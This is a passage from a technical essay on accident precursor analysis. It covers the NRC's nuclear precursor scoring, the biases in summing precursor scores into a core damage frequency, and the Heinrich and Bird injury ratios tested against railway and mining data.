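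Many precursors never receive an exact score. When inspectors attribute a fault to a failing by the plant's operator, the NRC usually rates it through a separate inspection process, and the precursor programme can adopt that rating. A white finding means a ΔCDP between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, yellow means between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and red means 10⁻⁴ or higher. Eight of the ten precursors of 2024 came from inspection findings, so Hunter gives a numerical score for only two.

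### Event trees and fault trees

The NRC has a computer model of each plant that combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with an initiating event and branches at each barrier, according to whether the barrier works. Each path through the tree is a possible sequence of events, and some end in core damage. A fault tree traces the failure of one barrier back to pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors. Some of these failures can disable the barrier alone, while others do so only in combination.

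To score an initiating event, the analyst sets the probability of the event and the failure probability of everything that failed to 1. Equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability, because treating it as certain to work would give every event that ended safely a score of zero. The model then multiplies the probabilities along each path to core damage and adds the results.

The analyst first scores the event without allowing for repairs or improvisation by the crew, and then considers what the crew could have done. To get credit for a backup system, the plant must show that written procedures for it existed at the time, that operators had trained on it, and that they would have had enough time to use it. A second analyst and a manager check the work, and the plant has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

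### A transformer fire at Waterford

On 21 March 2024, a main transformer at Waterford failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also damaged startup transformer B, which should then have supplied outside power to one of the plant's two groups of safety equipment. An emergency diesel generator supplied that group instead. Meanwhile, the valves that regulate feedwater had switched to manual control, and too much water flowed into the steam generators. The excess water cooled the reactor coolant and lowered its pressure until operators reduced the flow by hand. The pressure fell low enough to trigger the emergency injection signal but recovered before the pumps injected any water.

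The NRC modelled the event as a reactor shutdown with the loss of startup transformer B. The tree below greatly simplifies that model, and I invented its probabilities to reproduce the published score.

Suppose that the plant has three emergency feedwater pumps, and that any one of them can cool the reactor. Pumps A and B have electric motors with separate power supplies, and each fails 1 time in 100. Pump C runs on steam and fails 1 time in 20. Pump B also fails if it has no electricity. With startup transformer B out of action, its power depends on a diesel generator that fails 3 times in 100, so pump B's total failure probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.04. The probability that all three pumps fail separately is then

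0.01 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The pumps could also fail for a shared reason. In 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin and clogged the suction strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps. If common-cause failures of this kind add 1 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of losing all three pumps is 3 × 10⁻⁵. Finally, suppose the crew fails 1 time in 5 to restore another water supply before the core overheats. The CCDP is

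3 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶.

The table compares this result with an ordinary shutdown and with a permanent loss of main feedwater, in which the crew cannot restore another supply.

| Event in the simplified tree | Pump B fails | All three pumps fail | Crew fails to restore water | CCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shutdown | 0.01 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Shutdown with transformer B lost | 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
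| Main feedwater permanently lost | 0.01 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The top row shows why the NRC needs an exception for initiating events. In this tree, even an ordinary shutdown scores above 10⁻⁶, so a fixed threshold at that level would make every shutdown a precursor. The bottom row corresponds to the plant-specific threshold, which for the real Waterford is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC scored the transformer fire at 6 × 10⁻⁶, below this threshold, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

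Four months later, reactor 1 at the South Texas Project lost its outside power and shut down. This event scored only 4 × 10⁻⁶ but counted as a precursor because that plant's threshold is lower. The annual number of precursors therefore depends on thresholds that differ between plants, rather than on one fixed level of risk.

Doubling the crew's chance of failure from 1 in 5 to 2 in 5 would double the score. This chance is harder to measure than the reliability of a pump, because operators rarely face the same emergency twice.

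### How the record developed

For their first report, published in 1982, the programme's analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The report was controversial because the scores implied a high average rate of core damage. A second report found 58 precursors for 1980 and 1981, or 29 a year, compared with about 15 a year in the earlier period, when fewer reactors were operating.

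Later counts are lower, partly because the definition changed. The early reports included events with very small scores, some below 10⁻⁹. The 1987 report first separated events below 10⁻⁶ from the rest, and counts from 1988 on exclude them. Readers can use Sattison's figures to apply the same limit to earlier years.

| Year | Precursors reported | With a score of at least 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 48 | 33 |
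| 1985 | 63 | 40 |
| 1986 | 34 | 19 |
| 1987 | 63 | 33 |
| 1988 | 32 | 32 |

The reported count fell by half between 1987 and 1988, but the number of events above the limit hardly changed.

Other changes to the scoring are harder to undo. The first analysts used one set of event trees for each of the two main American reactor types, with only four initiating events. Later analysts sorted the plants into classes, and from 1994 they used 75 plant-specific models to cover more than 100 reactors. In the 1992 analyses they began to allow for extra backup equipment, which lowers scores. They added earthquakes to the scoring of degraded conditions in 2018 and high winds in 2020, which raises scores. Some events were never scored. In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information.

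Screening has also changed. In the 1970s and 1980s, analysts usually dropped an event if one piece of safety equipment had failed but its duplicate still worked. Such failures can score above 10⁻⁶, so the NRC believes its early counts are too low. The number of reports has also fallen. The NRC expected about 1,500 for 1999 (Travers, 1999, *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*), roughly nine times the number in 2024. Fewer faults and narrower reporting could each explain part of that drop.

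Because of these changes, Sattison advises against using the reports to determine overall trends in risk. The NRC, however, finds a statistically significant fall in the rate of precursors from 1969 to 2023 and concludes that safety appears to have improved, though it recommends considering other evidence too.

The most serious events provide better support for the NRC's view. Its list of significant precursors includes 41 events from 1969 to 1979, 12 from the 1980s, 3 from the 1990s and 1 since then, at Davis-Besse in 2002. The list excludes Three Mile Island, where core damage occurred. Analysts used simplified calculations until 1992, which may have made some early scores too high. But the change in methods is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because 13 of the 41 events from the first period scored at least 10⁻² and would still be significant if every score from that period were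 ten times too high.

Precursor counts have changed much less in recent years. Hunter reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history, with no significant trend over the decade. He tested nine overlapping groups of precursors and found a trend in only one, a decrease at boiling-water reactors (p = 0.05). If the nine tests were independent and no underlying rate had changed, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one p-value that low.

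Hunter takes the lack of a significant increase as a sign that plants are managing risk effectively. But with about seven precursors a year, a moderate increase could easily go undetected. Diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, equalling the record from 1990–1992, yet their ten-year trend is not significant either. The failed diesel at Susquehanna accounts for two of those 16 because it counts once for each of the site's two reactors.

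The NRC still reports on the programme every year, and published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* on 16 June 2026. In a separate report to Congress for the 2025 financial year, it listed no abnormal occurrences, a category that includes significant precursors, at commercial nuclear plants.

### Why nuclear power suits this method

Few industries record their precursors as completely as the US nuclear industry. Reporting is compulsory, the reports follow a standard format, and the NRC stations inspectors permanently at every plant. Penalties for failing to report are severe, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". The main gap is minor faults, because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system with several. Analysts partly make up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional risk specialists.

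The physics is also well understood. Engineers can calculate how much heat the fuel produces after a shutdown, how much water is needed to remove it, and how long the crew has before the core overheats. They can therefore work out which combinations of failures lead to core damage, including combinations nobody has ever seen.

Many of the failure probabilities come from equipment that plants test regularly, so analysts do not have to infer them from precursors that ended harmlessly. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, for example, evaluated the unreliability of emergency power systems from 1998 to 2024. Pooling data across plants makes such estimates much more precise. Suppose each reactor has two diesel generators, each is tested monthly, and 1 test in 100 fails. A single reactor would have a failure about once in four years. The 95 reactors that the NRC oversees, according to Nuclear Engineering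 International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, would together have about 23 failures a year, enough to measure the failure probability to within about 20%.

Most of the NRC's plant models do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to assess these hazards from other studies. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama has the highest score on the list of significant precursors, 0.4. It started when an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to a seal around some cables. The fire disabled all of reactor 1's emergency core cooling systems, and operators had to cool the reactor with pumps intended for other purposes.

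## Adding event scores into a catastrophe rate

The NRC scores precursors one at a time, but its early precursor reports also combined the scores into a core damage frequency, the average number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. The obvious method is to add the scores and divide by the exposure:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of CCDPs / reactor-years.

*The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) showed that adding CCDPs together overestimates the rate of core damage, because analysts count observed failures as certain but still give equipment that worked its usual failure probability. Each CCDP is a probability of core damage, so ten events with a CCDP of 1 in 1,000 each add up to 0.01 accidents, but the expected number is lower.

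### Why the sum is too high

Suppose a plant has 0.1 initiating events a year and two barriers. Each barrier fails 1 time in 100, independently of the other, and core damage follows only if both fail. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ a year.

An analyst who scores every initiating event by the NRC's rules gives it 0.0001 if both barriers worked, 0.01 if one failed, and 1 if it led to a core damage accident. The table shows how much each outcome adds to the sum in an average year, in units of 10⁻⁵. The last column is for a plant with linked barriers, described in the next part of this section.

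| Outcome of the initiating event | Score | Independent barriers | Linked barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both barriers work | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Only the first fails | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Only the second fails | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Subtotal without core damage | | 2.96 | 2.78 |
| Both fail (core damage) | 1 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Sum of all scores | | 3.96 | 12.78 |
| True rate | | 1.00 | 10.00 |

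With independent barriers, each of the four outcomes contributes about as much as the entire true rate, 10⁻⁵. Any one of them alone would give nearly the right answer, but adding all four counts the same risk four times, so the expected sum is 3.96 × 10⁻⁵. The average score gives each barrier a failure probability of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, which is twice the real value of 0.01. The sum is therefore about four times too high with two barriers and eight times too high with three.

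Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) found the same problem in their own method in the programme's second report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. If a barrier fails in 3 of 100 initiating events, the analyst enters a failure probability of 1 for those three events and 0.03 for the other 97. This gives 3 + 97 × 0.03 ≈ 5.9 failures, almost twice the real number. They acknowledged that their estimate was biased and wrote that work on an unbiased method was under way.

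In practice the overcount may be smaller. Most of the failures in their data came from routine tests, and these set the usual failure probability. If a barrier fails much more often in real events than in tests, the 97 successes add little and the total stays close to 3.

Degraded conditions can add to the overcount. If each barrier in the example is out of action 1% of the time because of lasting faults, the ΔCDPs for those faults add another 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Cottrell and colleagues avoided this by adding only the scores of the 30 precursors, out of 58, that included an initiating event. They then added an allowance for losses of feedwater, since plants did not have to report most of them.

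### Barriers that fail together

If the second barrier fails 1 time in 10 when the first has failed, although each still fails 1 time in 100 overall, the true rate rises tenfold, to 10⁻⁴ a year. But if the analyst still scores events as though the barriers were independent, the expected sum over events without core damage falls slightly, from 2.96 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.78 × 10⁻⁵, because some single failures have become double failures, which the sum excludes.

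If the scores leave out the link between the barriers, the link can raise the sum only through core damage accidents, and there is a 90% chance of having none in 1,000 reactor-years. The record would contain about 100 initiating events and about two single failures whether or not the barriers were linked. An analyst who knew about the link would give a single failure a score of 0.1, and the expected sum without core damage would then be 2.78 × 10⁻⁴.

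The early reports did allow for links between failures of duplicate parts in one system. Cottrell and colleagues assumed that a fraction β of a component's failures would also disable its twin, and set β at 0.12. If each of two pumps fails 1 time in 100 and one has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.01, or about 13%, compared with 1% if the pumps were independent. They quoted published values of β from 0.03 to 0.3 for different reactor pumps, which would give chances from 4% to 31%.

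They generally multiplied the failure probabilities of different systems as if the systems were independent, unless the event itself had revealed a link. They noted that one badly trained team could maintain both systems. A plant's layout can also raise the risk, even without any common-cause failure. Suppose cooling requires both system A and system B. Each has two trains (parallel sets of equipment), and each train of A works only with the same-numbered train of B. The plant loses cooling if both trains of either system fail, but also if train 1 of one system and train 2 of the other fail. If each train has a 1% chance of failing, the real chance of losing cooling is about 4 in 10,000, while scoring the systems separately gives 2 in 10,000.

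### Other estimators

One way to avoid the double count is to count at only one point on the pathway. In *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, Lewis (1984) did this by multiplying the probability of a precursor by p. He took simplified estimates from the *Reactor Safety Study* as his prior and updated them with the observed number of precursors and the absence of melts.

Johnson and Rasmuson proposed a Bayesian method that uses successes as well as failures. In the example with two barriers, if each barrier failed once in 100 initiating events, its estimated failure probability would be about 1%. Multiplying the two probabilities by the rate of initiating events gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ a year, and each failure counts only once. They also used the estimated rate to calculate the probability that at least one core damage accident would have occurred in a past period, as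 a measure of how close the industry had come to one.

Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson developed three other estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared them with the simple sum on precursors from 1990 to 1993. The paper was meant to settle how much the sum's upward bias matters in practice, but it could only compare the estimators with one another because nobody knows the true core damage frequency. Any statement about an estimator's bias therefore rests on theory. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several estimators by simulation. The researcher sets the true rate in a simulation and can measure each estimator's error directly, but the results apply only to plants that resemble the simulated ones.

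Published scores put bounds on the simple sum for 1990–1993. Sattison's table lists one precursor from those years with a score between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², 30 between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, 33 between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and 35 between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, so the total is between about 0.004 and 0.04. Dividing by four years of operation at somewhat over 100 reactors gives a core damage frequency between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, before any correction for double counting.

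If the analyst has left out a link between barriers, none of these corrections will reveal it, but data on faults found in tests may help. If 100 plants with the linked barriers each tested both barriers once a month, together they would find both failed about 1.2 times a year, compared with 0.12 times if the barriers were independent. The difference would be clear within a decade, provided that the cause of the link is also present during tests.

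Using such data requires a prior that connects the relevant failure probabilities. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) considers a safety system that may perform differently in tests and in accidents. The two failure probabilities are correlated because the equipment is the same. The paper models this correlation with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint distribution with a chosen degree of dependence, and demonstrates the method on hypothetical precursor data.

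Suppose half of all pumps are sound and fail in 0.5% of tests and 2% of accidents, while the other half are poor and fail in 2% of tests and 10% of accidents. Before any tests, a pump has a 6% chance of failing in an accident. If it then fails 3 of 100 tests, it is about 94% likely to be poor, and its chance of failing in an accident rises to 9.5%. An analyst who treated the probabilities of failure in tests and in accidents as unrelated would leave the estimate at 6%.

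The hierarchical method that Yang and colleagues applied to the Deepwater Horizon spill can also allow failure probabilities to differ between data sources.

### The estimates for 1969–1981

The programme's first report put the core damage frequency for 1969–1979 between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Analysts later revised this to 2.3 × 10⁻³. Cottrell and colleagues estimated 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 1980–1981, a fourteenfold drop, but they advised readers to take it only as a sign of a downward trend.

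The estimated rate depends heavily on Three Mile Island, which the first report gave a score of 1. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, pointed out that one accident in 432 reactor-years already gives a rate of about 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The more precise figure is 2.3 × 10⁻³, so an analyst could have reached the revised figure from the accident alone. At 95% confidence, one accident in that exposure is compatible with any rate from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻², a range that includes the estimate for 1980–1981.

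Basin and colleagues suggested treating only the early part of the Three Mile Island accident as the precursor and assigning probabilities to the later failures. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, agree that a score of 1 leads to overcounting, because the stuck valve could have closed and the same circumstances would not always end in core damage. But a low score has to be credible given what happened. If a stuck-open valve led to core damage only once in 1,000 times, ten such events would have had only a 1% chance of producing an accident.

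The scores of other events were also disputed. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, rescored most of the 52 highest-ranked precursors in the first report, and all but one of its scores were lower. For the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC's analysts had assumed that high-pressure cooling was certain to fail, while INPO put the probability at 5%. INPO also lowered the estimated chance of failing to depressurise the reactor from 25% to 6%, and of losing low-pressure cooling from 10% to 1%. The fire's score fell from 0.39 to below 0.004. Basin and colleagues, who worked for the company that had done much of the original analysis, attributed much of the difference to systematic bias between the two groups of experts.

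A disagreement of this size over a single event can matter more than the double count, because a few high scores make up most of the sum. The listed scores for initiating events in 1980 and 1981 add up to about 0.018. Two events that scored about 0.005 each account for more than half of that: a loss of power to instruments at Crystal River 3 in Florida, and a loss of battery power and a diesel generator at Millstone 2 in Connecticut. If either score had been ten times lower, the sum would have fallen by a quarter.

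Basin and colleagues recommended using the sum to compare periods, and warned against treating it as an absolute core damage frequency or a forecast. Plants often fix the faults that an event reveals, so its score may describe equipment or procedures that no longer exist. The NRC considered the programme's most reliable use to be identifying important accident sequences. The reports for 1984, 1985 and 1986 gave no average core damage frequency, only the number of precursors in each range of scores.

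### Comparison with real accidents

Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents at commercial power stations: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Over about 15,000 reactor-years, that gives a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

The interval assumes independent accidents, but one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting the Fukushima accidents as one leaves three in total, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. If the average rate had been 10⁻⁵, the upper limit that guidelines set for new plants, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 1 in 2,000. At 10⁻⁴, the limit for old plants, it would have been 19%. The record therefore rules out 10⁻⁵ as a historical average for the world's reactors, but it doesn't establish the rate at a modern plant.

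Wheatley and colleagues also added up precursor scores for four groups of countries and listed the contribution of the accidents separately. Multiplying the rates from the other precursors by the reactor-years gives the number of accidents expected from those precursors alone.

| Region | Reactor-years | Rate from other precursors | Accidents implied | Accidents observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 1 |
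| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 1 |
| Total | 14,900 | | 3.2 | 5 |

The third row leaves out four reactors at Fukushima Daini, a neighbouring plant that the same tsunami flooded. One of the plant's four outside power lines survived, and the crew prevented core damage. Including these reactors would add about 0.4 to the implied total.

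A total of 3.2 or 3.6 is close to the observed number, whether one counts five damaged reactors or three separate accidents. This is some evidence that precursor sums give the right order of magnitude. But Wheatley and colleagues derived the scores for events outside the United States from ratings on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7, and describe the results as very imprecise. Errors may also have cancelled out. If the double count inflated the sum by a factor of three, as in the two-barrier example, the corrected total would be about one accident, which would suggest that many scores were too low. Scoring each reactor separately also doesn't show that three could melt at the same site in the same week.

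The American rate fell greatly, even with Three Mile Island left out. From 1980 onwards, the rate from precursors averages 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. The remaining 860 or so reactor-years, before 1980, must then have averaged about 10⁻³, some 17 times as much. Cruder early scoring may explain some of the difference, but Wheatley and colleagues credit the retrofits and lessons that followed Three Mile Island.

They conclude that the precursor record supports the plant models' estimates for American reactors, which are below 10⁻⁴ and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵ for plants with good safety systems and little exposure to external hazards. But the two kinds of estimate are not independent, because the precursor scores also come from plant models. If a model omits a hazard or underestimates a failure probability, both estimates can be too low. The observed events provide an independent check on how often initiating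 events and faults occur, but a much weaker one on whether the remaining barriers would have held.

### Events outside the plant models

According to a 2010 NRC status report cited by Wheatley and colleagues, the agency's plant models had not captured 30% of the precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. For 1980–1981, Cottrell and colleagues had similarly attributed about 47% of their estimate for pressurised-water reactors, the more common of the two main American types, to sequences that their standard event trees could not easily represent.

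The 30% is a share of events, while the 47% is a share of the estimated rate. If the 30% had the same average score as the rest, including them would raise a sum based on the other 70% by a factor of 1.4. A few high-scoring events among them could raise it much more. To score such precursors, analysts had to extend the model or build a separate event tree, which they could do only after learning from the event what was missing. The figures therefore provide little information about pathways that have not yet produced a precursor.

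The model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, 309 event trees and 21,730 basic events, such as component failures and human errors. Its documentation runs to over 10,000 pages, and only specialists can follow it. Even with this much detail, Wheatley and colleagues note, nobody can prove mathematically that the model's list of accident sequences is complete. They propose using simpler models, shared between plants of similar design, to give order-of-magnitude scores to more than a hundred events around the world. This would make comparisons between countries easier, but the simpler models would omit more of each plant's particular features.

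### Whether the standard calculation is biased low

Double counting makes the precursor sum too high. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the plant models' own calculation is too low. In its basic form, that calculation multiplies the average rate of initiating events by the average fraction of time for which the barriers are unavailable. This is correct if initiating events arrive without regard to the state of the barriers. If they tend to arrive when the barriers are down, the calculation needs another term:

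core damage frequency = average event rate × average unavailability + covariance of the two.

Return to the plant with 0.1 initiating events a year and a 1-in-10,000 chance that both barriers are down. Suppose that the weather is rough a tenth of the time, and that initiating events and barrier failures are both 11 times as common then as in calm weather. The averages can stay the same, with 0.55 initiating events a year in rough weather and 0.05 in calm, and an unavailability of 5.5 and 0.5 in 10,000. But the true core damage frequency is

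0.1 × 0.55 × 0.00055 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.00005 = 3.25 × 10⁻⁵,

more than three times the product of the averages.

Wortman and colleagues claim that the covariance can never be negative, because an initiating event does not suddenly repair a broken barrier. The standard result would then be either correct or too low. They add that nobody can calculate the size of the error from operating records, because the changing propensity for an initiating event cannot be observed directly.

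The claim about the sign does not follow, because operators can choose when to take barriers out of service, even if initiating events never repair anything. If the plant in the example does most of its maintenance in calm weather, so that unavailability is 0.5 in 10,000 in rough weather and about 1.06 in 10,000 in calm weather, the true rate is 0.75 × 10⁻⁵ and the standard calculation overestimates it.

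Modellers can also remove much of the error by treating different conditions separately. An analyst who calculated one rate for rough weather and another for calm would get 3.25 × 10⁻⁵ in the first version of the example. The Leibstadt model similarly uses 26 initiating events for earthquakes and three for extreme winds. Fault trees can include failures that the initiating event causes, such as the loss of electric pumps after a power cut.

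Wortman and colleagues cite Fukushima, where the tsunami washed away 12 of 13 emergency diesel generators. That is a serious example of dependence, but it does not fit their formula well, because the formula uses the state of the barriers just before the initiating event, when the generators were still available. The danger at Fukushima came from one event that disturbed the plant and destroyed its barriers, which a model can represent if its builders think of it.

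They also argue that a core damage frequency may not exist. They define it as the long-run average for one reactor that could suffer core damage repeatedly, and that average may not converge if the climate changes or engineers keep fixing faults. *Characterizing the Probability Law on Time Until Core Damage With PRA* (2020) notes that the standard assumptions imply an exponential distribution for the time left until core damage, so a plant's remaining time would not depend on its age. These are good reasons not to use one constant for a plant's whole life. A regulator can still ask for the probability of core damage in the coming year under present conditions, which does not require a long-run average.

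Precursor data address part of the objection about timing. Analysts score initiating events together with the faults present at the time, so if barriers tend not to be working when initiating events occur, the record will contain more high-scoring events. The data do not capture a link between barriers that has not yet appeared in an event, or a hazard on the scale of the Fukushima tsunami that has left no precursor at the plants under study.

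## Fixed ratios between minor and severe events, and aviation near misses

Outside nuclear power, few organisations have a plant model for calculating p, the probability that a precursor ends in catastrophe. Many have relied instead on a severity ratio, a fixed number of minor events for each severe one. If 600 near misses accompany each serious injury, a factory with 1,200 near misses a year should expect two serious injuries a year. The method takes little effort, but it fails if the ratio changes over time or differs between kinds of work.

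### Heinrich's and Bird's triangles

H. W. Heinrich published the best-known ratio in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents to the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) describes several later versions of the fixed ratio. Frank Bird, working for an American insurer, analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. He found 1 serious or disabling injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. A West German version had about 70,000 near accidents for every death.

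In Heinrich's triangle, 1 event in 330 causes a major injury, compared with 1 in 641 in Bird's. Both figures are averages over many kinds of work. Nobody can check Heinrich's figure because his original data are not available (Yorio and Moore, 2018, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*).

The triangles also stop at injuries that insurers see regularly. To estimate the rate of something that has never happened, an analyst would have to add another tier at the top, but the ratios between the existing tiers follow no apparent rule that would give its size. In Bird's triangle, the steps from the bottom to the top are 1 in 20, 1 in 3 and 1 in 10. In Heinrich's, they are about 1 in 10 and 1 in 29.

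Using a ratio in this way assumes that minor and severe events share the same causes, and that these causes produce severe outcomes in a constant proportion of cases. Safety researchers call the first assumption the common-cause hypothesis, which is unrelated to the common-cause failure of barriers. Heinrich asserted it in 1931 after reviewing about 50,000 accident reports and assigning each a single cause. The 1980 edition of his book, written with two co-authors, rejected the hypothesis.

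Wright argues that researchers have often confused the assumption that minor and severe events share causes with the assumption that they occur in a constant proportion. The same lapse of attention can make a train driver pass a red signal at a busy junction or on a stretch where no other train can cross, but only the first case could end in a collision. Shared causes are enough to make near misses useful for prevention, but estimating the accident rate from them also requires the constant proportion.

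### Tests of shared causes

Wright tested the common-cause hypothesis on 240 incidents at one British railway company. Seventeen had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. She identified 750 causes, sorted them into 21 factors such as attention, maintenance and rule violations, and compared each factor's share of the causes at the three levels of severity. Only the shares for training, procedures and errors due to lack of knowledge differed significantly. She concluded that the data gave the hypothesis qualified support. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) studied signals passed at danger on Dutch railways and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses.

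The British sample was too small to rule out large differences. Its 17 most serious incidents had only 78 causes between them. If a factor accounted for 5% of the causes of near misses and 10% of the causes of injuries, a sample of this size would fail to show the difference about half the time. The investigations also varied in depth. Formal inquiries examined all the deaths and injuries, while more than half of the near misses came from confidential reports by individual employees.

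Other studies that Wright reviews had mixed results. Salminen and colleagues (1992) compared 20 fatal accidents in Finland with 79 serious non-fatal ones and found that their causes differed significantly. Work habits, for example, made up 11% of the factors in the fatal accidents and 17% in the non-fatal ones. Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998) studied 371 blood transfusion events and found that near misses and actual events had similar causes if the real or potential outcome was harmful, but different causes if it was harmless. But they set a very strict threshold for statistical significance, so they could have overlooked real differences.

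The safety researcher Andrew Hale argues that only near misses with serious potential are likely to resemble serious accidents, and that each type of accident needs its own triangle. But potential is hard to judge. Staff using the British railway's confidential reporting system rated a third of the incidents as potentially fatal when asked what could have happened. Wright suggests that some may have exaggerated to get attention, while others imagined all the remaining safeguards failing together.

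### Tests of a constant ratio

The most favourable evidence for a constant ratio comes from a Shell site in Deer Park, Texas. Lozada-Larsen and Laughery (1987) compared what workers were doing before 408 major and 6,435 minor injuries. Handling materials preceded 26% of the major injuries and 21% of the minor ones, while assembling or dismantling equipment preceded 29% and 28%. For each of the six most common activities, the shares imply between 13 and 17 minor injuries per major injury. Wright objects that an activity is not a cause, so the study does not test the common-cause hypothesis. The objection is fair, but to estimate a rate, an analyst needs a ratio that varies little between activities, as this one does.

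This stability may not extend to disasters. Tinline and Wright (1993) found no correlation between lost-time injuries and accidental chemical releases, either within or between companies. In unpublished work at a Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that almost all lost-time injuries happened during activities unrelated to the chemical process, such as walking around the site and using stairs. This may explain the lack of correlation, since making stairs safer would reduce injuries without making a leak less likely.

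National figures in the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book also show the ratio changing with severity. Handling materials caused 25% of temporary disabling injuries but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity caused 13% of these severe outcomes but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Over about 40 years, the overall injury rate fell by 80%, while the rate of severe outcomes fell by 67%. Severe outcomes per injury therefore rose by about 65%, and an analyst who kept using the original ratio would have predicted too few of them.

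Yorio and Moore ran a much larger test, with data on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They asked whether the minor events at a mine in one year predicted a fatal accident there in the next. The sample included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. The table shows how much one additional event multiplied the odds of a fatal accident the following year, first without adjustment and then adjusted for hours worked and the other types of event.

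| Type of event | Number in sample | Effect on odds, alone | Effect on odds, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

All four types predicted deaths when taken alone, largely because mines with more working hours have more events of every kind. After the adjustment, the two most common types of injury had almost no predictive value, while events without injury still had a small effect. About three-quarters of the events without injury were falls of rock from a roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. But the adjustment did not include the type of mine, and 46% of the mines produced sand and gravel. Open gravel pits have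 no roof that can fall, so part of the remaining effect may reflect the greater danger of working underground.

The counts in the table don't form a triangle either. Events without injury were less than a quarter as common as injuries with lost or restricted days, because the law requires mines to report only certain kinds, such as roof falls, fires and explosions. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events without injury have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury. But effects on odds multiply, so the unadjusted figures imply about 25 and the adjusted ones about 16. When they classified injuries by working days lost, the pattern looked more like Heinrich's. They conclude that reducing minor events should reduce deaths, but by "an unknown proportion".

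### How an average ratio can mislead

A ratio can be correct for an organisation as a whole and still give the wrong answer when something changes. Suppose that activity A produces 900 near misses a year, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and activity B produces 100, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance. The expected number of catastrophes is

900 × 10⁻⁵ + 100 × 10⁻³ = 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109 a year.

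The average ratio is one catastrophe per 9,200 near misses, and it will hold as long as the mix of activities stays the same. If managers halve the near misses in activity A, the total falls by 45%, from 1,000 to 550. The fixed ratio predicts 0.060 catastrophes a year, but the true figure is 0.1045, a reduction of only 4%. Halving the near misses in activity B instead would cut the total by just 5% and the expected catastrophes by 46%.

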